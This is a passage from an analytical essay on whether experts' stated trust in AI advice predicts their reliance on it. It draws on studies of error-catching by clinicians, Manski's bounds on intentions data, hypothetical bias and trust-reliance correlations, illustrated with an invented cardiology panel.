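Even a weak review could be useful if it persuaded people to use a good system. In the earlier worked case, the cardiologist's expected loss from deciding alone was 60. If she refuses to use the system without a review, a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors cuts her loss to 34. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments, participants who could adjust the model's predictions made smaller errors than those who couldn't, because more of them chose the model.

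### Whether reviewers catch errors

The most direct evidence on catch rates in medicine comes from studies that plant errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

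If we treat the share they rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion as a catch rate, we can put it into the formula:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Expected loss with review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.8% | 34.1 |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 32.6 |
| High | 45.5% | 26.4 |

Without review the loss is 30, so only the very experienced radiologists would be worth their cost. The costs are invented, and the study involved mammograms rather than blood thinners and had far more errors than the 3% in the worked case. But even the best group missed more than half of the errors, and an expert who agrees to rely on AI "with oversight" probably expects a reviewer to do better than that.

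The clinicians in Choudhury's study caught half of the wrong recommendations, a higher share than any of these groups, but they also rejected about 16% of the correct ones. If each of those rejections led to an error, the expected loss would be about 185, more than six times the loss without review. In practice, though, many of the alternatives would be harmless.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictional cases. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's advice, and about 70% did. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive either error-free advice or advice with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. Those who got the flawed advice scored significantly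 lower on diagnostic reasoning.

This shows that neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the advice fully protected them. It doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because the comparison group had error-free advice. A physician who spotted every error and ignored the advice could still have scored lower than one who received good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulation that did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below it. A reviewer who reads a wrong recommendation may therefore be less likely to find the right answer than one who never sees it.

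Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and they didn't differ significantly in five areas, including diagnosis and treatment plans. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that physicians weren't directly adopting the chatbot's text. It may well be evidence against copying, but it doesn't show how often physicians catch the chatbot's mistakes. The notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the physicians, or if the physicians ignored it.

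Studies that measure overall performance can show whether adding a person helps on balance, because they include the effect of overturning good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved on the people's performance when people alone outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

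This creates a problem for a cardiologist who thinks the system is right more often than she is and wants someone like herself to check it. On average, such pairings lost some of the AI's advantage. She might still be right to want the check, because these experiments covered many ways of combining people and AI, and a reviewer who can veto advice is only one of them. An average across tasks also gives no special weight to rare, fatal errors.

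Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the pattern matches that of the 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI.

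*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model got a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have gained so little because they overruled good answers, which would be a failure of review, or because they asked the model worse questions than the researchers did, which would not.

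### When review works better

Defenders of oversight can reply that these averages include many badly designed review processes. Judging a finished recommendation at a glance is hard, and there are several ways to make it easier.

One option is to give the reviewer a different job from the AI's. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. For the blood thinner, the system could propose a date while a pharmacist checks the patient's kidney function and other medicines rather than judging the whole plan. This seems sensible, but the evidence is weak because the comparison was exploratory and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Combinations that divided the work could also have done better than other combinations but still worse than the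 AI alone.

A reviewer also needs to be good at the part they check. The 2024 analysis found gains where people were better than the AI, so a hospital that knows which kinds of case its reviewers judge better than the system should send them those cases. For example, a pharmacist's time is better used checking for a rare drug interaction that the system often misses than reviewing another routine hip operation.

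Making errors easier to verify should also help. The article on medical education reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check independently. The security experts' answers suggest the same. On the smallest network, they judged the rule wrong 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. On the last, more complex network, they judged the rule right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 3.3. The later rules may have been better, but the experts' comments suggest that some of them were checking only parts of a rule. One was unsure where the text that the rule searched for had come from. The four experts with at least three years of experience still judged the rule faulty in 11 of 16 cases.

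A reviewer could also write down a plan before seeing the AI's. In the forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people's predictions differed from the model's by 8.2 points on average when they saw the model's first, and by 18.7 points when they didn't see them. Seeing the advice first seems to have pulled people towards it. That helped accuracy in the experiment because the model was better than they were, but it would be bad for a reviewer whose job is to notice when the model is wrong. This is only an inference from a forecasting task, though, and writing a separate plan for every patient would make each review cost more.

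The evidence on training and explanations is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors have had AI training or use the model in a collaborative workflow. But the physicians in the automation-bias trial had 20 hours of training, and their scores were still lower when the advice contained planted errors. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, while the article on medical education warns that they can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Both could be true if explanations help people accept good advice but also make bad advice more convincing. Reviewers would then perform better on average while catching fewer errors.

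A hospital that plans to rely on review can measure its catch rate by giving its intended reviewers past cases seeded with known errors and the same amount of time they would have in practice. It should count both the errors they catch and the correct recommendations they overturn. At a 3% error rate, a test with 30 errors needs about 1,000 cases, which takes a lot of reviewers' time. A hospital that can't spare that time could use a higher error rate, but should expect the result to overstate its reviewers' catch rate.

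## What the answers imply about later conduct

Even a reviewer who catches every error can't help if the cardiologist acts before the review. Some of the 61 panellists who asked for oversight may skip it when busy, and some of the 18 who said "yes" may never follow the system's advice. To see how much we could learn from a survey about experts' later conduct, we can treat each answer as the expert's forecast of her own behaviour, and first assume that she forecasts it as well as anyone could.

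### How much a yes could reveal at best

Manski (1989) made a generous assumption about yes-or-no questions in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1990. He assumed that respondents have rational expectations, which means that they know their true chances of acting. Of all the cardiologists who put their chance of following the advice at 70%, for example, 70% would follow it. He also assumed that respondents answer "yes" if their chance is above one half and "no" if it is below.

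Let s be the share who say "yes". Each of them has a chance of acting between 0.5 and 1, and everyone else has a chance between 0 and 0.5. The share who will act is smallest if everyone who said "yes" is at 0.5 and everyone else is at 0:

0.5 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = 0.5s

It is largest if everyone who said "yes" is certain to act and everyone else is at 0.5:

1 × s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.5s

These bounds are always 50 percentage points apart, however many people answer. Manski gives an extreme case in which everyone has a 51% chance of acting. They all say "yes", and about half act. They all gave the best forecast that a yes-or-no question allows, though a researcher might conclude that those who didn't act had misjudged themselves.

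Suppose the evaluator removes the middle option from the invented panel's form, and of the 61 who chose it, 40 move to "yes" and 21 to "no". Now 58% say they would follow the system without review. On Manski's assumptions, we can expect between 29% and 79% to do so the next time it disagrees with them. So even if the panelists know themselves perfectly, a 58% majority doesn't show that most of them would rely on the system.

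With three options, the range is wider. The 18 who said "yes" are still between 0.5 and 1, and the 21 who said "no" are still between 0 and 0.5. If a conditional answer gives no information about unreviewed reliance, the 61 who gave one could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The lower bound is then 0.5 × 18 = 9, and the upper bound is 18 + 61 + 0.5 × 21 = 89.5.

| Treatment of the answers | Lowest share relying without review | Highest share |
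|---|---|---|
| No middle option, 58% say "yes" | 29% | 79% |
| Three options, conditional answers uninformative | 9% | 89.5% |
| Three options, conditional answers counted as "no" | 9% | 59% |

Someone who asks for a check may not have considered what she would do if nobody could check. The last row is therefore uncertain, even though her request seems to imply that she wouldn't go ahead without one. The model questionnaire includes a question about this case. If 40 of the 61 said they would go ahead anyway, the evaluator would be back at 29% to 79% without having removed the middle option.

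The bounds also depend on the cut-off of one half, which makes sense if a mistaken "yes" and a mistaken "no" are equally bad for the respondent. An expert speaking on the record may be more careful and say "yes" only if her chance of following the advice is at least 90%. If the whole panel did that, 58% saying "yes" would imply that between 52% and 96% of its members follow the advice. Juster's results for car buyers suggest that wording alone can change the cut-off, so an evaluator can't assume it is one half.

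### Deciding now and forecasting later

Manski also distinguishes between asking people whom they expect to vote for and asking whom they would vote for if the election were today. A person can sensibly answer the two questions differently, because she may learn something before election day.

The cardiologist could be in the same position. Suppose an audit of the system will report next month, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will find no serious fault. If it finds none, following the system would be better than keeping to her own plan by 10 on the earlier scale of losses. If it finds one, following the system would be worse by 40. If she has to decide today, she should refuse to follow it, because 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10. But if the evaluator asks whether she expects to follow the system after the audit, she should say "yes", because she probably will.

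Many would-trust questions, like the first item of the model questionnaire, ask for a decision now. Manski prefers to ask about expectations when the aim is to predict behaviour. The questionnaire's third item, about the next 100 patients, is closer to a question about expectations.

### Testing the best case

Manski tested his assumptions on a large survey of Americans from the high-school class of 1972. In autumn 1973 they reported what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and a year later they reported what they had done. In the best case, at least half of those who expected to do something should have done it, along with at most half of those who didn't expect to. These are the results for men:

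| Activity | Did it, among men who expected to | Did it, among men who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 80% | 42% |
| Academic courses | 67% | 6% |
| Military service | 67% | 1% |
| Vocational or technical courses | 16% | 3% |
| Homemaking | 9% | 0.4% |

The first three activities fit and the last two clearly don't. Manski thinks chance is an unlikely explanation, since most of the groups contained thousands of people, and he could see no obvious event that would have kept so many of them out of vocational courses. But men who expected to take such a course were about five times as likely to take one as men who didn't expect to. Would-trust answers could fail in the same way, ranking experts roughly correctly by how likely they are to act on the advice but greatly overstating how many will.

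Other tests are also mixed. In a fertility survey that Manski examined, 66% of women who intended to have more children had one within five years, compared with 12% of those who didn't intend to. This fits the bounds, but only 41% of those who intended to have their next child within two years did so. In *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures*, Bemmaor (1995) derived bounds on the share of buyers from a model of stated buying intentions and found them consistent with actual purchases in several data sets.

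All these tests require that no single event changes everyone's behaviour at once. If the hospital's insurer announced it would no longer cover doctors who follow AI advice without review, almost the whole panel might stop, and the share relying on the system could fall far below 29% even though everyone had forecast honestly and well. This is a bigger risk for a panel from one hospital than for a national sample of car buyers.

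### Ordered answers and stated probabilities

An evaluator could try to narrow the range by offering more answer options. *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* (Das, Dominitz and van Soest, 1998) extends Manski's argument to ordered categories, such as bands for how often the cardiologist will follow the system when they disagree. With more than two categories, what her answer implies depends on how she turns her uncertainty into a single choice.

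Suppose she doesn't know whether her hospital will promise to support doctors who follow the system. If it does, she will follow it most of the time, and otherwise hardly ever. Her probabilities might be:

| Share of disagreements in which she follows the system | Her probability |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 40% |
| 20–40% | 15% |
| 40–60% | 5% |
| 60–80% | 10% |
| 80–100% | 30% |

She ticks 0–20% if she picks the likeliest band, 20–40% if she picks the one that contains the median, and 40–60% if she goes by her mean, which is about 45%. Each rule implies a different test. Among people who pick their likeliest band, that band should be the most common outcome. Among those who pick the median, no more than half should end up in higher bands and no more than half in lower ones. Among those who go by the mean, the average outcome should fall in the chosen band.

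Das and colleagues applied these tests to predictions that Dutch households made between 1984 and 1989 about how their income would change over the next twelve months. Of 2,139 predictions of a moderate fall, only 25% came true. Households later reported no change in 53% of cases and a rise in 12%. These predictions failed the first two tests, and the households' actual incomes also suggest that they were too pessimistic. Predictions of no change or a moderate rise passed.

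Dutch incomes had fallen sharply in the early 1980s, and Das and colleagues suggest that this may have left people pessimistic for years. They couldn't rule out other explanations, including events that affected many households at once. If bad memories were the reason, a cardiologist who had once used a poor AI system might similarly keep underestimating how often she would follow a better one.

The extension doesn't help with "yes, with oversight", because it requires the categories to be amounts of one behaviour. But if the 61 had ticked "uncertain" instead, and we knew that people used "uncertain" for chances between 30% and 70%, the bounds on unreviewed reliance would narrow to 31% and 67%. Manski warns that the cut-offs in questions of this kind may vary between respondents in ways the researcher doesn't understand.

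Asking for a probability avoids the cut-offs. If everyone has a 51% chance of acting and says so, the average answer is 51%, which is also the share we should expect to act. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, adds that a percentage is more likely to mean the same thing to different people than a phrase such as "fairly likely". In the surveys he reviews, respondents used the whole scale from 0 to 100 and typically rounded to the nearest 5.

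Asking for a probability avoids the vagueness of a "yes", but the answers vary a lot in accuracy and can be badly wrong. In 1994, working American men put their chance of having no health insurance a year later at 15% on average, and 15% of a new sample had none in 1995. But they put their chance of a burglary at 16%, while only 5% of the later sample reported one. In a different survey, 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before the age of 20 at 20% on average, compared with a historical rate of 0.4%.

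Manski considers rational expectations "implausible in the extreme" in many settings. A person who wants to know her true odds faces the same problem as an economist with too little data. A cardiologist who has seen ten AI recommendations has little evidence for estimating how often she will follow the next hundred.

### When the choice isn't real

Economists have mostly studied hypothetical bias by asking people whether they would buy something at a given price, then comparing the answers with real purchases. People tend to say "yes" more often than they pay. To reduce the bias, researchers have proposed reminding people of their budget and of other things they could buy, or warning them that respondents usually overstate what they would do, a method called cheap talk. They have also proposed asking people afterwards how sure they are and counting only the confident answers.

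Blumenschein and colleagues compared cheap talk and the certainty question in *Eliciting willingness to pay without bias* (2008). Their subjects were people with diabetes, and the product was a programme in which a local pharmacist would help them manage the disease. One group got a real offer at $15, $40 or $80, and other groups answered a hypothetical question about the same offer. Cheap talk had no significant effect. The bias disappeared when the researchers counted a hypothetical "yes" only if the person was "definitely sure" rather than "probably sure".

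Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2008), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, set those results beside similar experiments with other patients. People also rated their certainty from 0 to 10, which allowed a comparison of the two follow-up questions:

| Answer or purchase | Diabetes programme | Asthma programme |
|---|---|---|
| Said "yes" to the hypothetical offer | 45% | 38% |
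| Said "yes" with certainty of 8 or more | 36% | 23% |
| Said "yes" and "definitely sure" | 24% | 14% |
| Bought when the offer was real | 26% | 12% |

In a third experiment, on a programme for managing blood fats, 32% said "yes" and there was no significant bias to remove.

The last two rows match closely, but each group had only about 90 people, so the margin of error on the difference is more than ten percentage points. The two rows also describe different people. Among those with diabetes, 7 of the 23 real buyers described their health as poor, compared with 1 of the 22 who were definitely sure. With so many characteristics to compare, this difference could be chance. Still, a correction can get the total right while picking out the wrong individuals.

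The best cut-off also varies. Blomquist and colleagues needed one close to 10 to reproduce real purchases. They cite studies of donations to environmental causes in which a cut-off of 8 worked well, and another study in which even "probably yes" was enough.

They also used data from 118 people who had said "yes" and then got a real offer to estimate how the chance of a real purchase rises with certainty. For a price at which half of people say "yes", their equation gives about a 15% chance of buying at a certainty of 5, 71% at 8 and 95% at 10. An evaluator shouldn't apply these percentages to cardiologists, since 99 of the 118 were deciding whether to buy chocolates or sunglasses.

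Even the share of confident answers varies between products. Among people who said "yes", 38% were definitely sure about the asthma programme, 54% about the diabetes programme and 79% about the one for blood fats. At those rates, anywhere from 7 to 14 of the 18 panellists who said "yes" would be definitely sure, so the evaluator has to ask them how sure they are.

In three experiments where a hypothetical offer came before a real one, none of the 212 people who said "no" to the hypothetical offer went on to buy. Yet when Juster compared buying intentions with probability ratings, households that had said "no" went on to buy 32 of the 67 cars. The results probably differ because Blomquist and colleagues asked about a purchase "here and now", while Juster waited six months, long enough for an old car to break down. A cardiologist's "no" may therefore be a good guide to what she would do that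 day, but not to what she will do months later.

### Intentions and behaviour

Psychologists have compared intentions with behaviour across a much wider range of actions. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.53 between the two, so intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in what people did.

A correlation shows whether people with stronger intentions act more often, but it doesn't show whether they act as often as they say they will. Suppose three cardiologists expect to follow the system in 90%, 60% and 30% of disagreements, and actually follow it in 60%, 40% and 20%. The correlation is perfect, but each forecast is 1.5 times the actual rate.

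A correlation between what experts intend and what they later do also doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed their intentions. A cardiologist who already uses the system every day will probably say that she intends to follow it, and then carry on out of habit. A colleague persuaded to give the same answer wouldn't have that habit. In a chapter on health behaviour, Prestwich (2015) notes that Sheeran's analysis didn't address whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour.

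Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions and then measured what they did. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

As a rough illustration, suppose that before training, half of the cardiologists on a ward intend to follow the system and half actually follow it. If we convert the two effects with a normal curve, a training session of average strength would raise the share who intend to follow it to about 75%, but the share who do so to only about 64%. A hospital that judged the session by a survey at the end would overestimate its effect on what the cardiologists do.

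### Carrying the evidence over to experts

None of these studies involved AI advice. Manski's bounds are arithmetic and apply to any decision, provided that experts know how likely they are to act as they say, share a known cut-off for answering "yes" and don't all change course because of the same event. A cardiologist who has used the system for a year can more easily judge that likelihood than one who has just watched a demonstration.

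The results on hypothetical bias depend more on the setting. Saying "yes" to a pharmacist's programme is free, while buying it costs up to $80, which helps explain why people overstate their willingness to buy. With AI advice, the easier answer to give may be the cautious one. A cardiologist who says "no" or "yes, with oversight" looks responsible and gives up nothing, but when she is short of time, she may find it easier to follow the recommendation. The survey would then understate how often people rely on AI advice without reviewing it, and counting only the confident yeses would lower the estimate further. An evaluator should therefore also ask people who say "no" how sure they are.

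Much of the research on intentions comes from health psychology, where the intended behaviour, such as regular exercise, often takes effort. People who intend to exercise may forget or be too tired. Accepting a recommendation already on the screen takes almost no effort, so a cardiologist who intends to accept it may well do so more reliably than these studies suggest.

Checking a recommendation takes effort, because she has to open the notes, find the kidney results and perhaps wait for a pharmacist to call back. If the findings of the health studies apply to any part of her answer, they probably apply to her promise of oversight. The model questionnaire covers how often she would follow the system with and without a review, but not how often she would go through with a review when one was available. An evaluator could add the question "Of the next 100 recommendations, how many would you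 check, or have checked, before acting?" The hospital could then compare her answer with its records.

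## Testing the ratings against reliance in experiments

Hospital records can show whether a cardiologist did what an AI system advised, but they rarely show what she would have done without the advice. To test whether trust ratings predict reliance, researchers therefore need experiments that distinguish experts who follow the advice from those who would have made the same decision anyway.

### Measuring reliance

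In the usual experiment, people answer a question on their own, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this design.

Suppose a cardiologist works through 100 old cases this way. In each one she chooses between stopping the drug two days before surgery and stopping it five days before, and we know which choice was right.

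| Her first answer | The AI's advice | Cases | Cases where her final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66 | 66 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

She was right in 76 cases on her own, the system was right in 86, and her final answers were right in 85.

The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which a person drops their first answer for the AI's. The cardiologist and the system disagreed in 30 cases and she switched in 15, so her switch rate is 50%. The rate doesn't show whether she switched in the right cases. Two colleagues with the same first answers could have the same switch rate as her but different numbers of right answers. One who switched in 15 of the 20 disagreements where the system was right, and in none of the 10 where it was wrong, would finish with 91 right answers. One who switched in 5 of those 20,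 and in all 10 where the system was wrong, would finish with 71.

Reporting separate rates for right and wrong advice is therefore better. When the AI and our cardiologist disagreed, the cardiologist followed 12 of the AI's 20 right recommendations (60%) and 3 of its 10 wrong ones (30%).

If the answer is a number, experimenters can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance:

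weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If she first says two days, the system says five and she settles on four, the weight is (4 − 2) / (5 − 2), or about 0.67. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when her first answer matches the advice, and it doesn't show whether moving toward the advice was a good idea.

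Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. Ten of the 22 studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which looks at the final answer in every case. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, which looks only at cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. The same cardiologist gets very different scores:

| View | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
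| Traditional | 7 of 14 wrong recommendations (50%) | 8 of 86 right recommendations (9%) |
| Appropriateness | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

On the traditional view, her main problem is following bad advice, but on the other, she more often fails to follow good advice. The traditional figures include four cases in which she and the system made the same mistake. Those mistakes harm patients but aren't evidence that she relied on the system. The figures also include 66 cases in which both were right from the start, which makes her underreliance look rare.

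The remaining two studies took a "dominance" view, in which reliance is judged by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. By that standard, the system helped our cardiologist in 12 cases and harmed her in 3. Confusingly, the label for dropping a wrong answer to follow correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance", so anyone comparing studies has to check the definitions.

The rates based on disagreements are the most useful for testing a would-trust question, because only a disagreement shows whether the expert would give up her own plan. But asking for a first answer may change what she does. Once she has committed to a plan, she may be more reluctant to drop it than on the ward, where she could read the recommendation before anything else. In the forecasting experiment described earlier, people stayed closer to the model's predictions when they saw them before making their own.

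The participants are a bigger limitation. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Most of the measures also assume that each case has one right answer and people accept or reject the advice as a whole. A cardiologist who reads a full treatment plan from a chatbot may follow only half of it, and none of the rates above would record that properly.

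### Whether trusting people rely more

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews experiments that measured both trust and reliance, which it calls dependence. It describes the average correlation between the two across people as "quite low". An earlier version, in Patton's dissertation, gives an average of 0.15, with individual results from −0.23 to 0.71.

The 0.15 figure is slightly uncertain. Patton calls it a weighted average in one place and gives 0.13 in another. The unweighted average of the 25 listed correlations is 0.145, and weighting them by number of participants gives about 0.165. The abstract of the 2024 article gives no figure. The conclusion would be the same with any of these numbers.

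A correlation of 0.15 means trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both are normally distributed, a person above the median in trust has a 55% chance (½ + arcsin(r)/π) of being above the median in reliance. In the invented panel, about 27 of the 50 experts who trust the system most would be among the 50 who rely on it most. With no relationship, we would expect 25.

Much of the wide range in the correlations could be chance, rather than evidence that trust matters a lot in some settings and not in others. The 0.71 comes from six people in a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, which also produced a correlation of −0.16, again from six people. Visser and colleagues cite that study for the observation that people use automation they trust and don't use automation they distrust. With six people, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to nearly 1.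 The seven correlations from groups of at least 100 people run from −0.06 to 0.44 and average about 0.20, though they come from only two papers.

Some of the weakness may also come from how the studies measured reliance. Patton counted both agreeing with the automation and switching it on as reliance. In the worked example, a cardiologist who ignored the system would still agree with it in 70 of 100 cases, so agreement is a poor measure of whether she relied on it.

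*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task can also increase reliance while lowering trust. People who find the task difficult depend more on the automation, even when they could do better alone. But the automation also makes more mistakes on hard cases, and people who notice those mistakes trust it less.

Patton found a stronger link between trust and monitoring: people who trusted the automation more looked less at what it was doing, with an average correlation of −0.31. If it held up, this finding would help interpret a "yes, with oversight", because it suggests that experts who trust the AI more check it less.

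The evidence is thin, however. The −0.31 is the average of three correlations, from one study of 35 people and another of six. It leaves out a study of 45 people who could click to see more information before they accepted or rejected the automation's suggestion. The correlation in that study was 0.35, meaning that people who trusted the automation more looked more often. Including it weakens the average to −0.14. Patton left it out because clicking and reading take more effort than a glance. That is a fair reason, but opening a patient's notes to check a recommendation, as a cardiologist might, is much more like the task in the excluded study.

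People also monitor less when they are busy. In one of the workload studies that Patton reviewed, participants looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust in the automation fell. A hospital that treated a lack of checking as a sign of trust might mistake short-staffed wards for trusting ones.

### When one person's trust rises

The correlation across people compares the cardiologist with her colleagues, so it doesn't show whether she would rely on the system more if her own trust in it rose. A cautious doctor and a relaxed one may start with very different levels of trust but rely on the system equally, and both may still follow it more after its performance raises their trust.

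Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, came closer to testing this by measuring trust repeatedly. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. For each problem, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. Two groups of 30 people answered school science questions, one with an AI that stated its confidence accurately and the other with an overconfident AI. A third group, made up of 20 doctors, diagnosed synthetic patients.

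The researchers compared each trust rating with whether the participant switched to the AI's answer on the next problem, if the two disagreed. Trust and switch rate correlated at between 0.80 and 0.95 across the three groups. When participants trusted the AI more, they followed more of its wrong advice as well as more of its right advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

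These correlations measure something different from the 0.15, so they don't contradict it. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust level, calculated the switch rate for each level and correlated the levels with the rates. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. If there were 100 disagreements at each trust level from 0 to 10, and the switch rate rose steadily from 30% at level 0 to 70% at level 10, the correlation between level and switch rate would be 1, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions to switch would be only about 0.25.

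They also combined decisions from different people. If one participant always rated her trust at 3 and switched in 40% of disagreements, while another always rated his at 8 and switched in 70%, their combined decisions would show reliance rising with trust, even though neither of them ever changed. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of a person's trust going up from differences between people. A cleaner analysis would compare each person's decisions at high trust with the same person's at low trust.

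Even so, rising trust plausibly leads people to rely more, since the trust rating came before the decision it predicted and the participants had just seen whether the AI was right. Those same conditions make the result hard to apply to a would-trust survey. An evaluator typically asks once, before the expert has much experience with the system, and then wants to predict what the expert will do for months.

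Later experiments in the same series showed that people with similar levels of trust can rely on advice very differently depending on how it is presented. Participants answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. When their trust was below 5, they rejected 65% of its correct advice if it gave only an answer and its confidence, but 44% if it also explained its reasoning. When their trust was above 8, they followed 56% of its wrong advice if it gave only an answer and its confidence, but 42% if it also argued for the other answer. Each version had only 30 participants, but if the results hold more widely, a trust rating collected with one screen design is a poor guide to reliance with another.

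### When the system improves

Evaluators often want to compare systems rather than people, and to know whether a more accurate system gets both higher ratings and more use.

Experiments provide better evidence for the ratings. Patton found six articles that varied how often the automation was right, and both trust and reliance consistently rose as it became more accurate. People will use a system that is right 80% of the time more than one that is right 60% of the time, although they usually underestimate how accurate the system is. Several studies also suggest that people use better systems more often partly because they trust them more. That is harder to establish, because anything else people notice about a better system could raise both their trust in it and their use of it.

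Patton and Wickens report that improvements in the automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as reliance. At that ratio, if an upgrade raised a panel's average rating by 20%, we should expect reliance to rise by only about 10%. The ratings would correctly show which version people will use more, but a developer who expected use to rise by the same 20% would overestimate the increase.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an experiment with 75 people, both the automation's accuracy and participants' general readiness to trust automation predicted their later trust in it on the twelve-item scale. If an evaluator shows the old version to one hospital and the new version to another, a difference in ratings may come from differences between the staff. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by assigning experts to versions at random or by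 showing everyone both versions in a random order.

Trust doesn't closely follow a system's recent record either. Srinivasan and Thomason estimated participants' trust from the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, and these estimates correlated at only 0.35 with the trust that participants reported. Their best method reached 0.51.

People can also rate one adviser far above another and then act the same way with both. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ran an experiment with 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. The others had a chance to win £97 in a lottery and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, they discussed the choice with ChatGPT or another participant, or got no advice.

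People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found its advice more convincing. But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences in donations was statistically significant.

The experiment isn't strong evidence that trust had no effect on reliance. When they suggested an amount, the AI adviser averaged £36.70 and the human advisers £35.90. Suppose someone plans to give £27 and her adviser suggests £36. If she gives a human's advice a weight of 0.3, she donates £29.70. If she gives the AI's advice twice that weight, she donates £32.40. The difference is only £2.70, and the margin of error on each group's average was about £4, so the experiment wouldn't reliably detect it even if people relied on the AI twice as much as on the humans.

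The AI suggested an amount in only 64% of conversations, and the human advisers in only 33%. More than a third of the people who talked to a human didn't believe they had, although the main results were the same without them. The experiment does show that a large advantage in trust ratings needn't lead to different decisions. To test reliance itself, researchers would need both advisers to recommend an amount far from what people had planned to give.

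### Defending the ratings

A defender of trust ratings could argue that 0.15 reflects bad measurement more than trust. This argument has three main versions, and we can check how much each would help.

One is that the measures are noisy. A single trust item also picks up a person's mood and how they read the scale. A yes-or-no item loses even more information because, as Manski's bounds imply, it records a 51% chance of acting the same way as a 99% chance. Reliance is noisy too. If a participant sees 30 cases and disagrees with the AI as often as our cardiologist did, she will disagree about nine times, only three of them over wrong advice. Her measured overreliance can then only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

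Noise makes a correlation look smaller than it is. If a and b are the shares of the variation in trust scores and reliance scores that aren't measurement error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

If 70% of the variation in each measure is not noise, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of 0.21. If the figure is 50% for each, the true correlation is 0.30, and a person above the median in trust has a 60% chance of being above the median in reliance. So even with measures this noisy, the true relationship would not be strong. Patton's review also included any type of questionnaire, not only single items.

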